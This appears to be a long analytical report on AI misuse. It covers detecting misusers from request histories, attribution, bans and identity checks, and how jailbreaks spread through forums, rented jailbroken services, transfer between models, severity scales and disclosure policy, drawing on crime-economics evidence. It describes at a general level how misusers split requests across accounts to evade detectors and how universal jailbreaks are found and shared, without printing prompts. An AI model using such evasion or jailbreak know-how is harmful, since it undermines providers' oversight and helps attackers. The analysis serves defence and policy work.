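The last column comes from a detector that uses the user's whole history. It gives every request a suspicion score, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious ones, and uses a model to judge them together. Suppose a user has sent 400 requests, of which 20 were harmful and evenly spread. A detector that checks only the last 100 requests will include five of the harmful ones. One that keeps the 30 most suspicious could include all 20, if it scores them well.

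A score of 0.86 is a clear improvement, but the detector would still rank the harmless user as more suspicious than the misuser in about one pair out of seven. That may be good enough to choose accounts for human review, but not for automatic bans, especially as false alarms rose sharply when misusers mixed their harmful requests with many harmless ones. The users Brown and colleagues tested were simulated, and their harmless requests came from an existing set of biology questions. Real customers ask about far more varied things, so a provider would have to measure its own error rate.

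The method assumes that the provider can connect all of a person's requests. If our user spreads his 20 harmful requests over ten accounts, each account's history contains only two, and the provider may be unable to tell that the requests are harmful until it works out that one person controls all ten accounts. Shared access causes the opposite problem. If thousands of people use one stolen key, its history mixes all their requests with those of the company that owns it, so a detector that flags the key's "user" doesn't identify any one person.

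Brown and colleagues point out that switching between accounts takes time and money, and may itself look suspicious. The pool of nearly 5,000 accounts described earlier suggests that well-organised groups are willing to do it anyway.

### Will AI make attribution easier or harder?

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) gives arguments on both sides and calls his assessments preliminary and uncertain.

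Investigators often recognise attackers by the habits visible in their code and language. AI removes some of these clues. If Russian and Chinese hackers have the same model write an attack script, it is harder to tell from the script which of them used it. An attacker could also tell the model to imitate another group, which makes false-flag operations easier. Anthropic says that skill is no longer a reliable clue either, because individuals now run campaigns that would until recently have required many skilled people.

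AI can also help investigators search more data from more sources, and may find in days what would otherwise take months. Speed is useful because public anger fades and legal action becomes harder with time. Even if AI carried out an entire attack, investigators could still examine motives, who owned the servers, and the messages of whoever gave the orders.

Lohn also notes that attackers who depend on an AI company's servers give that company a chance to watch them and keep records. I think this matters more than the loss of clues in the code, at least for attackers who use hosted models. The victim sees a generic script, while the provider may have the whole conversation in which the attacker explained what he wanted. Identifying attackers would then become harder for victims and easier for providers, and much would depend on whether they share information with each other.

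When someone misuses a downloaded model, no provider has a log of it, so investigators have only what the victim finds and what the police can seize. As downloadable models improve, more of the serious cases may involve them.

### What happens after identification

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Anthropic can also ban users for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country, so this figure is not a count of dangerous people.

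The figure does suggest that the average ban involves little investigation. If a person spent five minutes on each account, the work would take 950,000 hours, or six months of full-time work for about 1,000 reviewers. Most of these decisions are therefore probably automatic, and detailed investigations like the ones behind Anthropic's threat reports must be rare.

Reports to the authorities are less common, but those about child sexual exploitation are still numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, because a user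 may not mention a target, a method and a time.

Police also request user data from providers. The table combines the figures for early 2026 with those in OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the previous six months.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data other than what users wrote or received | 224 | 146 | 620 |
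| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |
| **Total** | **309** | **209** | **794** |

Requests for user data more than doubled between the two periods, and OpenAI disclosed data in about two-thirds of those from the earlier period. We can't treat these requests as a count of AI misuse. For example, the police might want a suspect's chats because he confessed to a burglary in them, even though the model had nothing to do with the burglary.

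These figures don't include prosecutions, so the chance that a misuser will end up in court is unknown. That chance is part of q in the earlier formula, and prosecution carries by far the heaviest penalty. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad, but authorities may decide not to act on a referral.

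Microsoft also said that the members' reaction to its lawsuit showed a "powerful deterrent impact". The lawsuit clearly worried them, and losing the website disrupted their service. But some members responded by posting personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and they may have been worried without stopping. A count of requests made with stolen keys before and after the lawsuit would be better evidence of deterrence.

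It is also unclear how many banned users come back. Some operators in the cases described earlier returned within days, but those cases are not enough to calculate a rate. A provider that tried to measure it would face the same attribution problem, because it can count returning users only if it recognises them. If 400 of 1,000 banned users return and the provider recognises only 200 of them, it will report a return rate of 20% when the real rate is 40%. It will also be least likely to notice the users who are best at hiding.

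### Identity checks

Providers could check who people are before letting them use a model. Banks already have to check their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, and Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could build on those checks or require stronger proof of identity or payment. Such checks make banned accounts harder to replace. They also help the provider connect one person's accounts, which makes it easier to detect a harmful task split across those accounts.

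An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Azure customers had to give their real names, locations and contact details, and Microsoft limited who could use the OpenAI service, but the customers whose keys Storm-2139 stole could all have been who they said they were. To catch the thief, a provider has to notice a sudden change in how a key is used, or require a fresh login that someone with only the key can't complete. Criminals can also pay people with clean records to open accounts for them.

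Identity checks reduce users' privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and some would stop asking if the provider kept a copy of their passport with the conversation. A government could demand that the provider hand over both records. Stored identity records are also a target for thieves. In one theft that Anthropic investigated, criminals took hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from a technology company and threatened to publish the stolen data.

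Other people would lose access altogether, for example because they have no passport or bank account, or because the checking service doesn't accept their country's documents. Suppose a provider has 10 million users, and 1% of the honest ones can't pass the check. If there are 1,000 misusers and the check stops half of them, it shuts out about 200 honest people for every misuser it stops. That might be worthwhile for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, but not for one that mostly helps people write emails.

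## Does one actor's jailbreak make misuse easier for others?

Suppose the stranger from the first section, who gave up on a model that would not write ransomware, gets hold of the jailbreak itself and not only the news that one exists. In the earlier decision example, his chance of useful help was p = 0.2 and the effort cost him c = 10, so the attempt was worth 5. With a working jailbreak copied from a forum, p might rise to 0.6 and c might fall to 2. The attempt is then worth

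0.6 × 100 − 2 − 0.1 × 50 = 53

Most of the increase comes from his better odds, which add 40. The effort he saves adds only 8. He wants the money and fears a ban as much as he did before.

The same jailbreak also makes misuse worthwhile for people with much weaker motives. Someone who values the help at 20 instead of 100 would lose 11 by trying without the jailbreak, but with it the attempt is worth 5. A provider that was used to a few determined criminals could start to see casual ones as well.

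### From the finder to the second user

One person's jailbreak helps a second user only if he hears about it, gets a copy, finds that it still works and unlocks what he wants, and can use it without a rare skill. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could. Each percentage below is a share of those who got past the previous step. The numbers are invented, based on the assumption that the jailbreak reaches the second user in working order.

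| Jailbreak | Get a copy | Find it still works | Want what it unlocks | Can use it | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, on a popular forum | 20% | 50% | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Universal, on the same forum | 20% | 50% | 90% | 80% | 72 |
| Universal, but the provider blocks it quickly | 20% | 5% | 90% | 80% | 7 |
| Universal, but hard to use | 20% | 50% | 90% | 5% | 4 or 5 |

Fixing a jailbreak quickly limits misuse by others about as much as if the jailbreak had been narrow. Misuse by others is similarly limited when only experts can operate the jailbreak, although the provider has less control over that.

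A second misuser may also find the same weakness independently, even if the first keeps it secret. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it. AISI's testers are among the best in the world, so a novice would need far longer, but a well-funded criminal group might not.

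### Which jailbreaks can spread

In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published the draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks mentioned in the first section. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding up the scores.

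| Axis | What the assessor considers | What it means for a second user |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | How much he stands to gain |
| Breadth | How many distinct tasks or targets it works on | Whether it suits his aim |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the recipe into an attack | Whether he can use it |
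| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the recipe | Whether he ever gets a copy |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting models. A jailbreak that only a highly skilled prompter can use might still produce attack code that would impress a professional hacker. Few people could copy the technique, but the person who found it could sell the code to others.

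None of the axes covers how long the jailbreak will keep working. An assessor may raise the final level if the developer has no quick fix, but may not use an easy fix as a reason to lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious then if no other tool could have found it. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain. That zero alone makes the jailbreak CJS-0, even if it has spread widely online.

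A jailbreak's danger to others therefore changes over time, even though the jailbreak stays the same. Discoverability rises as the recipe spreads, and capability gain falls as ordinary tools catch up. The danger is greatest when many people have the recipe and ordinary tools are still well behind.

Adding the scores makes sense for a company deciding how urgently to act, because a confidential jailbreak can leak. But the total is a poor measure of how many people a jailbreak is helping now, because a confidential one can still score highly on the other three axes.

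The scale is also a developer's proposal for grading failures in products like its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support it in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, but they point out that developers like to boast about withstanding tests, which gives them a reason to understate what a jailbreak can do. Both authors have reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

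The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a similar framework in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework has four ratings from zero to three. Ease of discovery gets a zero if finding the jailbreak takes a lot of money or privileged access, and a three if anyone can look it up. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

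CNAS proposed a different set of axes, including "diffusion", which is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a prompt. Readers still have to make a technique work, but they can simply copy a finished prompt. This is roughly the difference between the last row and the second in the table above.

### People do share jailbreaks

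The first widely known jailbreak was a ready-made prompt called "Do Anything Now", which worked with almost any forbidden request on early versions of ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues (2024), who named their study after it, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023, and sorted them into 131 groups of related prompts. They found 28 accounts whose users had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts got answers to about 95% of forbidden questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

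People clearly copy, adapt and maintain jailbreaks, but it is much less clear how many of them want to hurt anyone. A person might post a jailbreak to show off or to get a chatbot to write erotica, and 10,000 people could read it without any of them attempting a serious crime. The models in the study are also very old, and today's classifiers would stop most of those prompts.

Public material still helps against some current models. FAR.AI's testers built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreaking techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that some of the toolkit's jailbreaks used pieces from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. The testers combined the pieces themselves, so this shows what a stranger could pick up from others, but not that misusers are doing so.

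More worryingly, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training its members in jailbreaking, so that they can get help with repairing weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. If the report is right, jailbreaking methods are passing from one misuser to others through direct teaching rather than a forum. But the report is second-hand, and it would take logs or seized devices to establish whether the trainees got any useful answers.

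Counts of posts on criminal forums are similarly hard to interpret. Security companies often publish the number of posts that mention jailbreaks or malicious AI tools. A rise might mean that more people have working jailbreaks, but it might also mean that one popular post was copied many times, or that fraudsters have found that other criminals will pay for jailbreaks that don't work. These companies also sell protection against the threats they count. Their figures help researchers decide where to look, but researchers still have to check whether the advertised jailbreaks and tools work.

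### Renting a jailbreak

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an investigation of Xanthorox, a toolkit sold in the criminal underground. Its sellers advertised it as a custom, privately hosted AI that could write malware, ransomware and phishing messages by itself. Google found that it ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Google's Gemini, which the sellers had jailbroken. Google then disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

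The sellers had lied about what they were selling, which is a good reason to distrust forum advertisements. But their customers did get access to commercial models, and didn't have to find a jailbreak or even know that the service relied on one.

Suppose the man with the hospital plan pays a fee to rent a jailbreak, and he counts the fee as a loss of 8. His total cost is 10, as it was before he had any jailbreak, but his chance of useful help is now 0.6, so the attempt is worth 45. Renting is nearly as good for him as copying the recipe, and he doesn't have to repair the jailbreak when the provider changes something.

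When someone resells jailbroken access, it spreads to paying customers, but the seller keeps the technique secret because publishing it would destroy his business. The provider can cut off all his customers at once by closing his accounts, at least until he opens new ones.

He can probably find replacements, because criminals also trade in stolen API keys. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, thieves take them from poorly secured open-source AI tools and resell them. The Storm-2139 network described in the previous section combined the two trades.

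Google saw persistent demand for AI tools on English- and Russian-language forums, and concluded that financially motivated criminals had not yet made any breakthrough in developing their own. The Xanthorox case is good evidence that one actor's jailbreak can become a product for others. Google's account doesn't include how many customers the service had or what they did with it, so it provides no evidence of how much extra crime resulted.

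### Does a jailbreak work on other models?

A jailbreak helps more people if it works on several companies' models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that attacks developed on freely available models could also succeed against commercial models they could not inspect. The attacks worked far better on OpenAI's models than on Claude. The researchers suspected this was because one of the free models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

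That explanation fits later work on similarity between models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent the same 2,622 prompts, most of them attempts to get harmful answers, to 82 models from 24 providers. They mapped the models, placing those that answered alike close together, and found that neighbours tended to be about equally easy to jailbreak. With only 50 prompts, they could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models quite accurately. Harmless questions worked nearly as well as harmful ones for making the map.

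They also tested whether a defence made for one model protects another. Using a defence from the nearest model on the map reduced successful attacks by 4.1% more than using one from a model by the same company. Three well-chosen models were enough to supply defences for all 82 models.

It seems plausible that a jailbreak is most likely to work on models that behave like the one it was made for, but Helm and colleagues did not test this. They measured how often jailbreaks worked on each model overall, not whether a prompt that worked on one model also worked on similar ones. Most of the models they tested are also old now. If it is true, though, a company that trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model could copy some of that model's weaknesses along with its skills.

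FAR.AI's tests show that jailbreaks transfer very unevenly between current models. The testers ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026 and estimated what an attacker with their toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
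|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The testers found hundreds of working jailbreaks for the two weaker models, but none was a universal jailbreak for the two stronger ones. FAR.AI calls its result a floor, which is fair because Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that someone else found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

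These costs also suggest where sharing matters most. A stranger who copies a jailbreak for Grok saves himself perhaps $58 and some trouble, so keeping that jailbreak secret would not hold him back for long. One who copies a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 could save more than $14,000, plus whatever skill the search would have needed. The better a model's safeguards are, the more its next misuser gains from somebody else's success. (FAR.AI's figures are for finding a jailbreak with its own tools, and it warns that they are not market prices.)

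Anthropic's scale has no axis for transfer between companies. A rival score does include it. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays for reports of weaknesses in AI models, uses this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3T + 0.3F)

Here V is the share of companies affected, M is the share of models affected, T is the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and F measures how good the answers are. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three companies out of five and seven models out of ten, adapts to two subjects out of three, and gets answers of 80% quality scores 6.95. If it worked on only one company's model, it would score 5.05. The formula has no term for how easily other people can get the technique, which also matters for a second user.

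### How long does a jailbreak last?

In the first table, the share of people who find that the jailbreak still works changes fastest. If one person knows a technique and that number doubles every two days, 32 people know it after 10 days and 1,024 after 20. A provider that fixes it on day 10 instead of day 20 keeps a working jailbreak from nearly a thousand people, though real growth would slow once most interested people had heard of it.

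Some fixes seem to work quickly. Anthropic restored Fable 5 less than three weeks after the US government acted on the Amazon report, with a new classifier that the company says blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. A new safeguard can also stop most old jailbreaks from working. *Explained*, a 2026 Business Standard article by Kumari, reports that Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts and that the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Anyone who knew which 440 or so prompts still worked could continue to use them.

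Other jailbreaks last much longer. One of the most effective prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection had been online for more than 240 days. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the maker of Grok, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A jailbreak might last for months because nobody at the company has read the report.

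Attacks that people have already found may also work on new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests each new release with attacks gathered in public competitions. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting past the chemical weapons safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates show that collected attacks sometimes work on the newest models, but not how old the successful attacks were.

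There is no record of how long each reported jailbreak kept working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want someone to publish how long jailbreaks take to fix on every model. Outsiders could then work out whether the typical jailbreak stops working in a day, before many people have heard of it, or in six months.

### What happened when software flaws became public

Security researchers have studied a similar question about software for much longer. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers. They looked for malicious files that exploited known flaws and checked whether those files had appeared before the flaws became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average.

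The number of attacks using a flaw rose to between 2 and 100,000 times its earlier level after disclosure. Until then, a few people had known of the flaw and used it sparingly against chosen targets. Disclosure let anybody use it against anyone who had not yet installed the fix.

This is the best measurement of the technique route in any field close to AI misuse, but it doesn't prove that disclosure caused the whole increase. The study covers only flaws that attackers were already using, and some of those flaws may have become public because the attacks were growing. The multiples also sound more dramatic when the starting number is tiny, since an attack that began on ten computers would need only a million victims to produce the largest increase. Still, a rise of this size would be hard to explain if publication had made no difference.

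### The case for disclosure and the case for secrecy

Despite such figures, most security experts favour disclosing software flaws, because defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. They usually want publication delayed, and researchers normally agree to keep a flaw secret for a few months while companies fix it. Since 1988, an American coordination centre called CERT/CC has taken reports of flaws, passed them to every affected company, and published them once there is a fix.

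Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for jailbreaks. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers often have no good way to report one. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that could help with chemical or biological weapons, but researchers have to sign agreements that can indefinitely bar them from discussing what they found, even after it is fixed.

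Secrecy on those terms can make spillovers worse. A researcher who won't sign may post the jailbreak on social media, where misusers can use it before the company reacts, or a less scrupulous one may sell it. A researcher who does sign may not be free to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Under Anthropic's more open programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks, anyone can report one without such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

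The argument for keeping a jailbreak secret is strongest before a fix exists. A hospital can respond to news of a flaw in its software by switching the program off or watching for attacks, but it can do almost nothing about a published jailbreak, because the attacker is using the model and the hospital might not use it. Early publication therefore helps misusers without helping their likely victims much. The harm is greater if the jailbreak gets the model to provide a recipe for a weapon, because people who already have the recipe will keep it after the jailbreak is blocked.

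Once a company that runs an AI model has a fix for a jailbreak, it can change the model's safeguards for every user at once. A software fix, by contrast, protects only the computers whose owners install it, which is why criminals go on exploiting old flaws for years. A jailbreak that no longer works on any model could be published quite safely.

It is hard to be sure that a jailbreak has been fixed. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, while a classifier learns from examples and may miss a variation on the same idea. A published description of a blocked jailbreak could then help someone find that variation. Google has stated that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of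 jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, disclosure after a fix is nearly as safe for jailbreaks as for software.

Open-weight models are an exception whichever side is right. Developers can't update copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak for one of them works indefinitely. But someone with the weights can often remove the refusal training altogether, so publishing a jailbreak may add little.

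Much of the disagreement goes away if we ask who should learn what. The company that runs the model needs the full prompt immediately, as does any other company whose model is vulnerable to it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement for sharing such information, dated March 2025 on the Forum's *Publications* page. Governments and the public mostly need to know how serious the jailbreak was and how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar rules, under which researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix but would keep the full prompts and harmful answers private. They also want an independent body to receive reports and warn all affected companies at once.

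An embargo of several months, which is common for software, may be too long for a jailbreak that a company can block in days and too short for one that exploits something basic about how models work. The right length depends on how fast the technique would spread or be rediscovered, which providers could measure as Bilge and Dumitraş did. After a jailbreak becomes public, a provider could search its stored requests for the same technique. Suppose it finds three accounts that used the jailbreak in the month before publication and 400 in the month after, of which 150 got harmful answers. It would then have to exclude researchers testing the report and link accounts that belonged to the same person. The remaining accounts would be the closest thing yet to a count of the people whom one person's jailbreak had helped. A provider that deletes requests after 30 days, as Microsoft's Azure service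 does, would have to start soon after publication, or it would lose the earlier requests it needs for comparison.

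## Does a visible safeguard failure make others more willing to try?

News of a jailbreak can reach people who don't learn the method. Someone who gave up on writing ransomware might read that somebody else got past the model's safeguards but not learn how. Knowing this doesn't itself improve his chance of success. The news can make him more willing to try only by changing what he expects, or by attracting so many other people that the provider can't deal with them all.

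Suppose he believed his chance of getting useful help was 0.1. With the costs and penalty used earlier, an attempt was worth −5 to him, so he stayed away. If the boast raises his estimate to 0.18, the attempt seems worth 3 and he tries.

His actual chance of getting useful help is still 0.2, so if the news persuades 100 people like him to try, about 20 will get it. With a working copy of the jailbreak, about 60 would. So the news does less harm per person persuaded, but anyone can pass it on.

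### Learning from other people's luck

Economists who built on Becker's work usually assumed that everyone knows the true chance of punishment. In *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime*, Sah (1991) instead modeled people who estimate it from limited information. Sah explained in an earlier version that most of this information comes from their own experience and that of their acquaintances. Past crime therefore affects present crime by changing what people have seen happen to others. Two groups in similar economic circumstances can end up with different crime rates, and crime can spill over from one group to another.

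The stranger might estimate his chance of success from the attempts he has heard about. If he knows of ten attempts, one of which succeeded, he puts his chance at 0.1. When he hears about one more success, his estimate rises to two out of eleven, or about 0.18.

But the man who boasted may have failed nine times first. If he had said so, the stranger would have counted two successes in twenty attempts, and the estimate would still be 0.1. People probably post their successes more often than their failures, so someone who relies on forums will tend to think jailbreaking is easier than it is. A person who already knows of ten successes in 100 attempts would raise his estimate only to 0.11 after hearing of one more success, so the same boast should affect experienced misusers less than novices.

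*Crime and Social Interactions* provides some indirect evidence that people influence each other's decisions to commit crimes. Crime rates vary more between cities than differences between the cities seem able to explain, and the paper explains the extra variation with a model in which one person's choices affect another's. The influence appears to be strongest for petty crimes such as larceny and car theft. However, a car thief's friends might learn from him both how to start a car without a key and how seldom the police catch anyone, and the variation between cities can't separate the effects of the two.

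### Too many cases to review

If a rise in offending strains enforcement, even people with accurate beliefs may become more willing to offend. Baliga and colleagues cite several crime-wave models built on this idea, including Freeman, Grogger and Sonstelie (1996) and Bar-Gill and Harel (2001).

If a provider's staff can review 100 accounts a day, they can catch every offender when there are 100, but only half when there are 200. Suppose 80 people would misuse the model even if they were certain to be caught. Another 420 would each gain 20 from trying, minus a penalty of 50 if caught.

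| People who try | Share caught | Expected penalty | Value of trying for each of the 420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 50 | −30 |
| 180 | 56% | 28 | −8 |
| 250 | 40% | 20 | 0 |
| 280 | 36% | 18 | 2 |
| 500 | 20% | 10 | 10 |

Two outcomes are stable with the same people, penalty and number of reviewers. Either only the 80 try and nobody else wants to join them, or all 500 try and nobody wants to stop.

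News of a safeguard failure could move the provider from low misuse to high misuse. If a rumour leads 100 of the 420 to try, they find that it isn't worth the risk and stop. If it leads 200 to try, trying becomes worthwhile and the rest follow, even if the rumour is false. Reversing this takes more reviews than preventing it. The provider can keep misuse low with 100 reviews a day, but once all 500 are trying, it needs more than 200 a day to make the 420 stop.

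The attribution model of Baliga and colleagues can't produce two such outcomes, because suspicion in it depends on how active each attacker is relative to the others. If there were a second equilibrium with more attacks, the attacker whose activity had grown by the largest proportion would be more suspect than before and face more retaliation. That attacker would then have reason to attack less, which contradicts the assumption that they attack more.

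For AI, overload may lower each misuser's risk by less than in the table, because reviewers also have to check innocent people. The earlier classifier flags 90% of misusers and 5% of everyone else. If 100 of 10,000 users are misusers, it flags 585 accounts, and 100 reviews cover 17% of them. If the number of misusers doubles to 200, it flags 670 accounts, and 100 reviews cover 15%. Each misuser's risk hardly changes because most of the flagged accounts already belonged to innocent people.

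Curious people could have a larger effect. If news of a jailbreak leads 415 of them to test it for fun and the classifier flags them all, the review queue grows from 585 to 1,000 and reviewers cover only 10% of it. Real misusers would then be less likely to be reviewed, even if nobody else had become willing to do harm.

Overload shouldn't affect penalties that don't need a reviewer. Most of Anthropic's bans are probably automatic, as the earlier estimate of reviewing time suggested, and software can ban 200 accounts as easily as 100. Overload would mostly affect detailed investigations and reports to the police.

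### How Austrian households reacted to inspections

Rincke and Traxler note in *Enforcement Spillovers* (2009) that earlier studies, such as Lochner (2007), had shown that people revise their estimate of risk after their own dealings with the criminal justice system. Rincke and Traxler asked whether people also react when the authorities catch someone else.

They studied the fee that Austrian households with a television or radio had to pay, which was €206 to €263 a year for a full licence. About 94% of households had registered. The fee agency wrote to the others and sent inspectors to those who didn't reply. The inspectors wore no uniform, drove their own cars and earned €20 for each household they registered. Evaders risked a fine of up to €2,180.

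Inspectors may choose towns with a lot of evasion, so simply comparing towns with many and few inspections would be misleading. Rincke and Traxler avoided this problem by using the record snowfall of the winter of 2005–06. The inspectors received no money for travel, so in heavy snow they stayed off mountain roads and worked in places that were easier to reach. Snow therefore changed how many evaders they caught in a town, independently of the residents' honesty.

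The data covered 1,275 municipalities over five months. On average, for every three evaders the inspectors caught, about one other household registered without being asked. In a town of 1,000 households with 60 evaders, catching 20 would lead about seven of the other 40 to register. The estimate is fairly imprecise. The 95% confidence interval implied by its standard error runs from about one extra registration for every seven evaders caught to more than one for every two. Rincke and Traxler reported the same three-to-one ratio in the version they published in 2011.

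People seem to have heard about the inspections rather than seen them, because the effect was about as large even in small municipalities where none of the households that registered were in the same building as a caught household or right next to one. The effect was also brief. Households reacted in the same month, and the previous month's inspections made no measurable difference.

Drago, Mengel and Traxler (2020), in *Compliance Behavior in Networks*, later found a similar effect in an experiment that varied the letters sent to suspected evaders. Households that received no letter became more likely to register when their neighbours received one. According to the Hertie School's *Contagious compliance*, the study used data on more than 500,000 households. The effect was mostly limited to close neighbours and was larger when the recipients were better placed to spread news.

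These studies are good evidence that enforcement against one person can change what others do. But they measured how people respond to stronger enforcement, whereas a jailbreak is evidence of weaker enforcement. Rincke and Traxler did not test whether people respond as strongly when enforcement falls. Some households may also have registered out of shame or because others were registering, rather than because they thought the risk had risen.

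### Police action against attacks for hire

The market for denial-of-service attacks is more like AI misuse. Websites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month to people who couldn't launch them themselves. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) counted attacks each week and estimated how far the counts fell below the level expected from the season and the long-term trend. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used similar methods to study two later waves of website seizures.

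| Event | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a large hacking forum closes its booter section | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: a British court sentences a man over a booter called vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks |
| December 2017 to June 2018: British police buy search adverts | British attacks stop growing | Until about August 2018 |
| April 2018: police close the booter Webstresser | −21% | 3 weeks |
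| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: police seize 49 domains | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| May 2023: police seize 13 more domains | No clear change | – |

The seizures may have frightened customers, but they also closed the websites those customers were using. The adverts are more useful for judging deterrence because they closed no websites. They appeared when people in Britain searched for booters, warned them that the attacks were illegal, and cost only a few thousand pounds in total. While the adverts ran, the slope of the American trend rose from 5.3 to 6.8, but the British slope fell from 3.2 to −0.1.

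If the adverts caused this, changing people's beliefs can reduce misuse even when the service works as well as ever, and presumably can also increase it. Collier and colleagues think the adverts undermined a common belief among booter users that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal. They doubt that the adverts worked by making people recalculate their risk of punishment. This evidence comes from only one campaign in one country, and Vu and colleagues mention that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term effects.

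The other figures in the table are also uncertain. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks had dropped and then matched them to events in the news, so some matches could be coincidences. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat the drop in December 2022 as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures.

News of a punishment can also provoke people. After police closed Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, probably as revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

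By the second wave of seizures, forum users were noticeably more afraid of arrest than five years earlier, but the number of attacks had already recovered. People saying they are more afraid is therefore weak evidence that they have changed their behavior. Booter operators may have been easier to discourage than their customers. Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 23 never returned, and some operators wrote that they planned to quit.

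### What providers could measure

No AI provider appears to have published the number of misuse attempts before and after a publicised jailbreak or wave of bans. So there is only indirect evidence that news of a safeguard failure makes other people more willing to misuse AI.

A provider could get direct evidence from its own records. It would choose a failure that received a lot of attention but whose method never became public, so that copying couldn't explain a rise in attempts. For several months before and after the news, it would count the accounts that sent seriously harmful requests each week, whether or not the model refused them. It would apply the same classifier to the whole period, because a stricter one adopted after the failure would flag more requests even if users' behavior hadn't changed.

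It would also need a comparison. Suppose the news is about hacking, and accounts sending harmful hacking requests rise from 1,000 a week to 1,300. If accounts sending harmful biology requests rise by 10% over the same weeks, the provider would have expected about 1,100 hacking accounts without the news, so there are about 200 extra. If 150 of those send one harmful request and never return, many of the people using them were probably just curious. The other 50 are more likely to belong to people whom the news made willing to misuse the model.

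The disputed claim in June 2026 that Fable 5 had been jailbroken might have been a good test. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak wasn't real, the public heard about a failure but didn't get a working technique. But Anthropic later suspended the model for a time, so it would also have to look for changes in requests to its other models.

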